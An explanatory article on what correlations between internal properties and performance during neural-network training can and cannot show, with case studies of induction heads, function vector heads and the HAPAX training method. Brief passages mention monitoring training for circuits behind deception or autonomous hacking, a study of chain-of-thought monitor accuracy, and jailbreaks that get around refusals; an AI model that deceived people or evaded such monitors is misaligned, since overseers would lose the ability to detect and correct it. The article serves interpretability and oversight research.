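# Correlational Evidence from Training Dynamics and What Alignment Researchers Can Conclude from It

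## Correlation and cause in training runs

A neural network acquires its abilities through many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Researchers can measure the network's performance and its internal properties at many points during training, and the two often change together. For example, a test score may rise while an attention pattern (how strongly the model draws on each earlier word) or a direction in the activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output) grows stronger. Sometimes the internal property produces the higher score. In other cases both rose because training continued, or because one model was bigger than another, and the property had no effect on the score.

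A training run takes a model from random starting weights to its finished form. At each step, a language model reads a batch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to give more probability to the tokens that did come next. The loss is the error that these steps reduce, usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A token adds 0.69 to that average's sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the model gave it only 0.05. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that researchers save during the run. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, so two runs that differ only in seed differ only by chance.

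Pythia, a family of open language models used in many studies of training, has 154 checkpoints per run: one at the start, ten more in the first 512 steps, and one every thousand steps up to 143,000. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of ten per size. Each added run has a different seed, which changes the initial weights and the order of the training data.

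Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, have practical reasons to look for causes. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment techniques work by changing the training data, that the data shape the structures inside a model, and that those structures help determine how the model generalises. Researchers who want to remove a tendency to deceive therefore need to know which structure produces it, and to catch it early they need a structure to watch for. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes monitoring training for the circuits (groups of connected parts that carry out one computation) behind deception, manipulation or autonomous hacking, instead of waiting for the model to display these behaviours.

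Researchers can use a correlation for prediction without showing that it is causal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes developmental interpretability, the study of how a model's internals form, as a search for measurable signatures that can serve as proxies for the properties of interest. A signature can be a good proxy for a property without causing it. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for studying training as well as finished models, ranks three abilities by difficulty: predicting how a run will turn out, intervening when it goes wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably gives the wanted result. The paper points out that researchers can forecast a property by fitting a curve to past runs, without understanding what drives it.

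### Confounders, mediators and by-products

An internal property can correlate with an outcome, meaning the performance or behaviour being studied, for several reasons. The property may cause the outcome, or the outcome may cause the property. A third factor, called a confounder, may also change both by separate routes, as the length of training can. A property that training produces but that has no effect on the outcome is a by-product.

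A mediator is a link in the chain between a cause and its effect. If more training data leads a network to form a certain attention pattern, and the pattern raises the score, then the pattern mediates the effect of the data. Statistically correcting for a confounder removes a false relation, but correcting for a mediator removes a real one, and researchers cannot tell from the numbers alone which of the two a factor is.

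"Cause" can also mean either a necessary condition or a sufficient one. A property is necessary for an outcome if the outcome doesn't appear without it, and sufficient if adding the property is enough to produce the outcome. A network can have two separate routes to the same answer, in which case each route is sufficient and neither is necessary.

The possible confounders depend on what varies between the models being compared. Researchers compare checkpoints of one run, runs with different seeds, runs with different hyperparameters (settings that people choose, such as the learning rate or batch size), or models of different sizes and families.

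### Checkpoints of one run

The checkpoints of one run share an architecture, a dataset and a seed, but they come from different points in training. They therefore differ in everything that changes as training goes on, including the learning rate, which scales the weight updates and rises and falls on a schedule. A hypothetical run with five checkpoints shows how much trouble this can cause.

| Checkpoint | Property | Change | Score | Change |
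|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 10 | |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | 21 | +11 |
| 3 | 4 | +2 | 28 | +7 |
| 4 | 5 | +1 | 41 | +13 |
| 5 | 7 | +2 | 48 | +7 |

The levels of the property and the score correlate at 0.98, but their changes from one checkpoint to the next correlate at −0.96. The score changed little between checkpoints where the property changed a lot. Subtracting a straight-line trend from each series gives a similar correlation, −0.93.

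The correlation between the levels was guaranteed to be positive, because any two quantities that rise throughout training correlate positively, even if they are unrelated. A correlation has the same sign as the covariance, which is proportional to the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) over all pairs of checkpoints i and j. If both series rise throughout, the later checkpoint of any pair has the higher value on both, so every product is positive and so is the correlation. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, is then exactly 1.

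*TopoGeoScore* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.97 to 0.98 between a set of geometric measures and test accuracy within a run, and attributes them to all the measures tracking training progress. In *OmniVChat* (2026), a study of audio-visual dialogue models, the learning curves on three test sets each had a rank correlation of at least 0.932 with the training step.

The changes do not show that the property harms the score, though. If the property takes one checkpoint's worth of training to affect the score, its changes of 1, 2 and 1 should be paired with the score's later changes of 7, 13 and 7, and these correlate at exactly 1. Three pairs of numbers are very weak evidence of a delayed benefit, but the same ten measurements are compatible with a harmful effect, a delayed benefit or no effect.

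Series without any trend can mislead in the same way. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus an independent random step. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, examined the large correlations that such unrelated series can produce. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, proved that rank correlations have the same problem. As two independent random walks grow longer, their Spearman correlation does not shrink towards zero, and its standard deviation stays at about 0.47. The usual significance test assumes independent observations, and at 2,000 points it treats any correlation beyond ±0.044 as significant at the 5% level. The test therefore becomes more likely to find a false relation as the series grow longer. Checkpoints are not random walks, but each one starts from the weights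 of the one before, so saving twenty times as many does not give twenty times as many independent observations.

The usual remedies are to correlate changes, or to subtract a time trend and correlate what remains. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, did both in 90 fine-tuning runs of three language models. (Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model.) Their internal property was a measure of how differently individual training examples pull on the weights. Their outcome was the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data. The average correlation within a run was:

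- 0.84 between the levels
- 0.77 after subtracting a linear trend
- 0.47 after a quadratic trend
- 0.44 after a logarithmic trend
- 0.59 between changes over one epoch (one pass through the data)

A good part of the original correlation therefore came from shared progress during training, though how much depends on the curve chosen for the trend. The remaining correlation is fairly convincing because Li and colleagues treated runs, not checkpoints, as replicates, and the one-epoch changes correlated positively in 85 of the 90 runs. Removing the trend could also have removed part of a real effect, if longer training widens the gap partly by changing the property.

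*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) tracked two quantities through training in three environments. One was an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The other was the accuracy of a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. The paper smoothed both series, averaged them over three seeds, and computed a rank correlation for the whole run as well as correlations within moving windows of 50 evaluations. The windows give some protection against a correlation that arises only because both quantities rise during training. Smoothing weakens that protection because it makes neighbouring points more alike.

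### Seeds, hyperparameters, sizes and families

Runs that differ only in seed have the same length, architecture and settings, so none of these can confound a comparison between their finished models. Seeds are therefore the cleanest source of natural variation, but often a weak one. If ten runs all end with nearly the same amount of a property, the absence of a correlation is poor evidence against an effect, and with ten runs a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A single accident can also change both the property and the outcome. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers in accuracy, seeds 3 and 4 of their largest model, and these were the runs in which the loss had suddenly spiked. Any two things that a spike damages will correlate across seeds. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers who average over seeds have decided, usually without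 mentioning it, that seed-specific details are noise.

A hyperparameter sweep, a set of runs that differ in chosen settings, produces larger differences between runs, but those differences are no longer random. A higher learning rate, for example, can change an internal property and separately change the score, so the two can correlate without one causing the other. The correlation may also depend on the setting. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) measured the correlation between a form of curvature and the gap between training and test performance in a small image classifier. The correlation had the sign that the paper's theory implies with batches of 32 examples, but the opposite sign with batches of 8,192. The large-batch runs ended far from fitting their training data, so unfinished training may explain the reversal. Pooling runs across settings can hide or reverse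 a correlation that holds within each setting, an effect called Simpson's paradox.

Models of different sizes can differ in almost every other way too. Larger models often get more data and computing power, and their developers may refine them for longer. Pythia avoids part of this problem because all its sizes trained on the same data. Models from different families can also differ in architecture, training recipe and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) compared nineteen models in seven tokenizer groups and found that family predicted the agreement between models better than tokenizer did. It could not rule out a contribution from the tokenizer, and its design did not separate the effects of architecture, training schedule and hyperparameters.

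Models in one family are not independent data points. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. They fell into six groups, each a base model and its fine-tuned descendants, so a correlation across the 21 models rests on closer to six independent observations.

### Three rungs of causal evidence

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference, sorts causal questions onto three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, applies the scheme to a language model that refuses some harmful requests.

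To test for association, researchers collect prompts, record whether the model refuses (y = 1) or complies (y = 0), and check whether the activations h at some layer predict the result, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, they can conclude that an outside classifier can decode refusal from that layer. This doesn't establish that the layer computes refusal, because earlier layers could encode some other concept that affects both h and the refusal, a case of confounding within a single model.

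Intervention means overwriting the activations with a chosen value h̃ and leaving the rest of the computation intact. Researchers then compare the resulting refusal rate, written p(y | do(h := h̃)) in Pearl's notation, with the ordinary one. A difference shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). Joshi and colleagues treat inferring *the* mechanism from such an effect as confusing sufficiency with necessity: changing these components was enough to shift the output, but changing others might have done the same.

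Counterfactual questions concern one particular case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt on which a jailbreak worked. A correct answer applies to that one pass through the network, and extending it to other prompts requires a structural model of which variables influence which. Joshi and colleagues think that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really interventional ones. This may be too strict for claims about individual activations, since researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything before it identical. Their view is more persuasive for claims about a concept such as honesty, because nobody knows for certain which activations make up the concept and which ones should stay fixed.

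A pilot study of how often papers overreach examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half were open to a stronger reading than the method supported. This figure is rough because the papers were selected without a formal sampling plan and the language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the initial coding, under human oversight. A check of 43 claims found that 84% needed no correction.

### Finished models and their development

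Pearl's rungs don't specify whether evidence comes from a finished model or from its training. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, focuses on that distinction in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. Saphra uses "creationism" to describe methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how it developed, and argues that they invite just-so stories. A researcher finds a pattern that looks useful and supplies a purpose for it, when the pattern may be a side effect of training or, like the human tailbone, a vestige that has lost its function.

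In one example from Saphra's own work, text classifiers trained from different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. The team suspected that each cluster occupied its own basin, a region of the loss surface in which a run can become trapped. Alternatively, one cluster might just have contained slower runs that would join the other given time. Intermediate checkpoints provided evidence against this alternative, because models near the centre of either cluster became more tightly connected to it as training went on, although some models did move to the better cluster. Saphra states in the essay that causal claims require interventions, not just observation of training.

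A later essay, *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg*, turns this into a grid. Evidence may be observational, correlational (from natural variation across a population of models) or causal, and each type can come from finished models or from their development. Saphra's own case is syntactic attention, in which attention heads follow grammatical relations. In general terms the six cells look like this:

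| | Finished model | Development |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | One model has both the property and the ability | In one run, the property appears shortly before the ability |
| Correlational | Across many models, those with more of the property have more of the ability | Across many runs, those that form the property earlier gain the ability earlier |
| Causal | Changing the property in a trained model changes the ability | Suppressing or promoting the property during training changes whether or when the ability appears |

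The parable is about an African bird, the prinia, whose eggs carry markings unique to each female. The better explanation for the markings is that they help the prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. European naturalists, relying on observation alone, took them for camouflage. The finch's favoured hosts have more individual markings than other birds do, which is correlational evidence. Continents with a longer history of such parasites have more elaborate eggs, which is also observational evidence but concerns development. When a host species spreads to an island without parasites, it gradually loses the markings, which is a natural experiment on development.

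Under this classification, a correlation over the 154 checkpoints of one Pythia run is observational evidence. A correlation over more checkpoints from that run would still describe the history of only one model.

### Switching a part off and preventing it from forming

The two causal cells of the grid correspond to two kinds of experiment. A test-time intervention changes part of a trained model, for example by switching off an attention head, to measure the effect. A training-time intervention changes the training process so that a property forms earlier, later, more weakly or not at all. One way to do this is to add a regularizer, an extra term in the training loss that rewards or penalizes the property. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that test-time interventions show only whether the model needs a component at test time, not whether it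 needed the component while learning.

Switching off part of a finished model cannot show whether learning required that part, because the weights already contain the results of everything that happened in training. Suppose a network relies on a crude pattern at first, builds a better method on top of it, and then stops using the crude one. Removing the pattern from the finished model does no harm, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that it never mattered. Saphra compares such a pattern to webbing that evolves for gliding before an animal can develop wings. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a part that lost its function long ago may still be so entangled with its neighbours that the network breaks without it. Test-time interventions also give the later layers inputs unlike those they received in training, which alone can cause erratic behaviour. To find out whether learning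 required the part, researchers have to train a network in which it never forms.

Repeating the test-time intervention at each checkpoint is a step in that direction that takes less compute. The essay *How a model got its weights* describes a study of how Pythia models work out the meaning of an ambiguous word such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". Certain attention heads began to attend to the word that settles the meaning at the same time as the models began to separate the meanings. The timing alone did not show that the heads were responsible, so the researchers disabled them at every checkpoint. Disabling them had no effect early on, before the ability existed, but later impaired performance more than disabling random heads did. The models still kept some of the ability, especially the larger ones, where other heads did similar work. The result is good evidence that the heads contributed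 at each stage after the ability appeared, but it does not establish whether a model that never formed them would have learned the task some other way.

Switching features off at test time and holding them at zero during fine-tuning can lead to opposite conclusions. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) identified four internal features that were more active when a model reproduced content that its training data had warned against. With those features switched off at test time, the model still produced the content in 88% of cases. After fine-tuning with the same features held at zero, the rate was 0%. The paper attributes the difference to the association running through many redundant pathways, which made up for the missing features at test time. This is plausible, but further fine-tuning can change a behaviour by itself, so a matched run without the features held at zero would be needed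 to isolate the effect of the intervention.

A general weakness of training-time interventions is that they rarely change only one thing. Li and colleagues followed up their correlations with an experiment on image classifiers with constructed data, in which they evened out how strongly each training example pulls on the weights. The gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new data narrowed in all five runs, by about 4.5 percentage points on average, as their account predicts. But accuracy on new data fell by 1 point and training accuracy fell by 5.4, so the gap narrowed mainly because the networks had learned their training data less well.

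## Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models can learn a task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model continues with "late". Researchers call this ability in-context learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that it improves abruptly early in training, just when attention heads called induction heads appear. They proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Several teams have since tested the idea by intervening in finished models and in training.

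### The circuit and the two scores

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes its representation of each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A head computes a query from the current token and a key from each token up to that point. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query and adds information from them to the current position. Most transformers also have a multilayer perceptron (MLP) in every layer, which processes each position separately.

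An induction head continues the sequence "A B ... A" with "B". It works together with a second head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head, a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of B then holds a record that A came just before.
2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches positions with that record, so the head attends to B.
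3. The induction head copies B to the output, which makes B more probable as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't implement it, because each key in the first layer depends only on its own token, not on the one before it.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked this description in two-layer models and published the result as a comment on the paper. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase in loss that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, a simple rule based on exact matches avoided about 65% of the increase, and matching two preceding tokens instead of one added another 10%. The description of the previous-token head is therefore almost complete, but the induction head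 does more than follow the simple rule.

To find induction heads, researchers feed the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head gives, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first. If the sequence has s tokens and A(m, n) is the attention from position m to position n, the score is

(1 / (s − 1)) · Σ A(s + i, i + 1), summed over i from 1 to s − 1.

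A head that always puts all its attention on the right token scores 1. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so the head can't find the right token by guessing which word would fit. Because the score measures only attention, a head could score well while making the token it attends to less probable. Olsson and colleagues therefore also required an induction head to raise that token's probability.

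"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines a model's in-context learning score as its average loss at the 50th token of a text minus its average loss at the 500th. (The order of subtraction is sometimes reversed, which changes only the sign.) Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more text to go on, and the score measures how much easier. A score of 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) means that the probability the model gives the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, comparing geometric averages.

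Olsson and colleagues knew that many researchers used "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, the ability to learn a task from examples. They preferred this loss-based score, which doesn't test that ability, because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They assumed that it correlates with few-shot performance on average.

### The window between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers, from one-layer models to one with 13 billion weights. The in-context learning score was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4, and it stayed there. In the large models, this rise took perhaps 1 or 2% of the training run. The final score barely depended on size, and a two-layer model scored about the same as the largest one.

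The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply in the same window, and the training loss showed a bump. None of this happened in ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads.

The models' predictions changed as copying would change them. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement in language ability would not explain the second change.

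The paper graded its evidence separately for two claims and three kinds of model:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

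The boldest claim, that induction heads contribute most in-context learning in large models, thus rested on correlation. Olsson and colleagues listed several reasons why that correlation could mislead. One possible confounder was that models might learn at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would enable induction heads and many other mechanisms. The score would then rise as induction heads appeared, even if they produced only a small part of the improvement. A flat score after the window also does not show that the mechanism stayed the same, since a gain of 0.4 nats is harder to achieve once the model predicts the 50th token well.

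The timing evidence for the large models was coarse. Each had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, and the number of training steps doubled from one to the next. For four of the six, the relevant checkpoints came at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one fell inside the window. Two changes a billion tokens apart could have looked simultaneous.

The 34 models were also not fully independent. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and all the models saw the same tokens in the same order, except those trained on a different dataset. An unusual stretch of text could in principle have affected all the models that shared this data at the same point in training. The models trained on the other dataset, which contained only books, showed the same pattern, which is evidence against this explanation.

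The learning rate is harder to dismiss as an explanation in the small models. The paper reports that the window did not coincide with a scheduled change in learning rate, but the small models went through the window at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, and their learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion.

### Smeared keys and ablations

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. An ordinary key describes one token. Their "smeared key" mixes it with the key of the token before:

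kⱼ → σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key at position j, and α is a number that each head learns in training. The function σ turns α into a weight between 0 and 1. A smeared key at the position of B includes information about the preceding A without help from an earlier head. If induction heads drive the rise in the score, smeared keys should make the rise appear in a one-layer model and appear earlier than usual in a two-layer model, and both happened.

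The one-layer result also addresses the confounder that Olsson and colleagues had raised, a general ability to combine heads in different layers. A one-layer model has no such heads to combine, so this ability cannot have caused its higher score. This reasoning applies only to the experiment's small models, which had one or two layers. Smeared keys might also help with other computations that use the previous token. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large rise in the score, and that larger models could have other mechanisms.

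The team also ran more than 50,000 ablations across the checkpoints of the small models, each removing the output of a single head at test time. They held the attention patterns of later heads at their original values. In the models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. Only attention heads could supply it in these models, because without attention each prediction depends only on the current token. The inference is weaker in models with MLPs, because a removed head may have mattered only through its effect on later MLPs.

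Olsson and colleagues did not ablate the large models, because the computation required grows faster than model size. Instead, they gave examples of individual heads in those models. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 and also attended to the matching words when the text repeated a sentence in another language. Another scored 0.94. Given lines such as "purple frog: 2", it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination of categories, here a colour and an animal.

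Such cases led to the broader hypothesis that heads in large models perform a "fuzzy" version of induction. Such a head would complete "A* B* ... A" with "B", where A* resembles A and B* resembles B. A few hand-picked heads make this plausible, but they don't show what share of in-context learning works this way.

### Clamping during training

The suddenness of the change helped make the original correlation persuasive, since two sharp jumps at the same moment look less like coincidence than two slow rises do. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated why the change is sudden. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on a task built from images of handwritten characters. Each input showed two labeled characters and then one of them again, and the model had to give its label. The labels were random for every input, so the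 model could succeed only by using the context.

The networks first learned to choose between the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues then used a method they call clamping. From the start of training, they fixed some of the network's activations at the values a working circuit would produce, so the network had to learn only the rest. If the network then learns the rest smoothly, the sudden change must depend on the part they fixed.

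A simple model shows why this could happen. Suppose training has to find three vectors a, b and c whose product matches a target, with the loss

L = ½ Σ (a*ᵢ b*ⱼ c*ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

where the starred vectors are the correct ones and the sum runs over all i, j and k. The gradient for aᵢ, which determines how fast it changes, is

−Σ (a*ᵢ b*ⱼ c*ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ) bⱼ cₖ

with the sum over j and k. If b and c are close to zero, so is this gradient, however large the error. The same holds for b and c, so none of the three can grow quickly until the others have grown. The loss stays on a plateau and then falls fast. Fixing b and c at their correct values removes the plateau, and a improves smoothly from the start.

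The transformer behaved similarly. Clamping the attention of a previous-token head made little difference, but clamping everything the first layer contributes shortened the drop from about 200,000 training iterations to 75,000. When Singh and colleagues clamped the whole matching operation and left only the copying to be learned, the sudden drop disappeared. They concluded that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier work usually treated the copying as easy.

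The data affected the timing through these same parts. Adding classes of character slowed only the learning of the match, and adding possible labels slowed only the learning of the copying. Both changes delayed the sudden drop. These results are better evidence than checkpoints alone could provide, because they identify which part of the circuit caused each delay.

The study also shows how ablation can underestimate a part's importance. Removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head could reach about 98% accuracy with all the others switched off. Each head looked dispensable because the heads were redundant. Singh and colleagues also trained networks from scratch with only one second-layer head active. Each head could learn the task alone, but more slowly,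 so the additional heads sped up learning but weren't necessary for it.

These results all come from a task in which the right answer is always in the input. They show how a network learns to match and copy, but not whether it uses matching and copying for tasks such as giving the opposite of a word.

### Function vector heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Earlier research had identified function vector heads as carrying a compact description of the task, such as "give the opposite". Adding this description to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

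To identify function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. The function vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer:

S = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

where p̃ is the shuffled prompt, a is the head's output, ā is its average on intact prompts, and f(...)[y] is the probability of the correct answer y.

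Induction heads and function vector heads overlapped little. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on function vector score. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some function vector ability.

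The overlap between induction heads and function vector heads confounded earlier ablations. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads without regard to the overlap, accuracy on few-shot tasks fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they spared the top 2% of function vector heads, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads in models with more than a billion weights. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two ablations grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, which may help explain why studies of small models had favoured induction heads.

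The comparison somewhat favors function vector heads, though. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, but selected induction heads for their attention on random tokens. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, which prevents a direct overlap, but heads chosen for their effect on some few-shot tasks are likely to affect others too. This advantage cannot explain why removing induction heads hurt performance so little.

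Which heads seemed to drive in-context learning depended on how the researchers measured it. The result changed when they switched to the score from 2022, which they renamed the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this score more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew.

Induction heads might still matter as a stage in the development of function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt looked at eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the later function vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose, and no head changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

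Yin and Steinhardt drew two conjectures from this. Induction heads may be an early version of function vector heads, although that would not explain the function vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. Alternatively, function vector heads may combine induction with another function, and their induction scores fall as the other function becomes dominant. If so, removing heads with no induction component should have little effect, but it hurt performance considerably.

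The evidence for a developmental link is correlational. A head that is good at carrying information from earlier tokens could become an induction head first and a function vector head later without the first stage helping the second. Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing this by preventing induction heads from forming and seeing whether function vector heads still develop.

### HAPAX: training without a reward for copying

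Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. Their training method, HAPAX (from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text), leaves the text unchanged but removes the reward for predicting tokens that an induction head could have copied.

The method masks position j if the pair formed by that token and the one before it has already occurred in the same text. In symbols, the masked positions are

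M = { j : (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) for some earlier i }

and the loss is the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, ..., xₜ₋₁) over the positions that are not in M. If "Mrs Dursley" appears twice, the second "Dursley" does not count towards the loss. The model still reads it, and can use it to predict later words. A repeated single word does count, unless the word before it is also the same, because an induction head could not have predicted it.

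Şahin and colleagues had first tried to suppress the heads. When they penalised the attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. When they repeatedly reset the weights of any head that developed the pattern, a smaller model formed about three times as many such heads as usual. Both methods left the incentive to copy in place, and the networks developed other ways to copy.

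The main experiment compared two models with a billion parameters each, one trained with HAPAX and a "vanilla" one trained normally. Both followed the Pythia recipe for 19,900 steps, or 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX masked 13.2 billion of those tokens (31.7%). A model can predict this much ordinary text by copying, which helps explain why learning to copy leaves a bump in the loss curve.

Masking nearly a third of the tokens also reduces the amount of training, which could impair copying by itself. To separate the two effects, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with the same number of masked positions per text, but chosen at random. At step 5,000 they tested how often each model could complete a repeated sequence of random tokens:

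| Model | Copying accuracy at step 5,000 | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random mask | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Removing a random third of the training signal made almost no difference, so the loss of copying came from the particular tokens HAPAX masked. Few training-time interventions have such a direct control. However, this control ran only to step 5,000, so it does not cover the rest of the experiment.

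HAPAX reduced copying but did not eliminate it. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's copying accuracy was 66% below that of the vanilla model, a smaller gap than at step 5,000. Only one of its 128 attention heads ever scored above 80% for prefix matching, compared with 12 in the vanilla model, and its scores rose gradually over 1,800 steps instead of jumping. Six of its ten highest-scoring heads for prefix matching made the correct token less probable, compared with two in the vanilla model.

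Some of the remaining prefix matching may come from the random starting weights. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a trained layer containing a previous-token head into an untrained network, the highest prefix-matching score among heads in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect is small, but the heads that responded most were among those that scored highest in the vanilla model after training.

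### Results on tasks that copying cannot solve

The main test used 34 tasks whose answers require something other than copying, such as translating a word, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. Şahin and colleagues call these abstractive tasks. Each prompt contained five examples. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can score points by copying it. The researchers therefore also ran a target-excluded version, in which the correct answer never appeared among the examples. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

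| Task type (number of tasks) | Vanilla, standard | HAPAX, standard | Vanilla, target excluded | HAPAX, target excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering longer texts (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
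| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

In the standard version, the two models performed almost equally well overall. Of the 22 tasks with a statistically significant difference, HAPAX did better on 13 and the vanilla model on 9. With the target excluded, HAPAX did better on 26 of 28.

The second result does not prove that suppressing copying improves abstract learning. Under HAPAX, a token counts towards the loss only if it differs from every token that followed the same preceding token earlier in the text. This rewards the model for treating earlier continuations as unlikely. In the target-excluded prompts, every answer in the examples is wrong for the question being asked, so the same habit helps and copying hurts. On sentiment classification, the vanilla model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7% when the correct label was missing from the examples, while the HAPAX model's accuracy rose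 from 17.4% to 36.8%.

The standard version is biased the other way, since it rewards copying. Word forms and translation give the fairest comparison because they have so many possible answers that excluding the target hardly matters. HAPAX did better on both, although even there a tendency to avoid the answers in the examples may have helped it a little. It is safe to conclude that a model with much weaker copying learned these tasks at least as well. Accuracy was low in absolute terms, especially for translation, so the experiment is weak evidence about harder kinds of in-context learning.

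HAPAX did badly on tasks that require copying, as expected. When the task was to repeat the first of three listed items, its accuracy was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the vanilla model.

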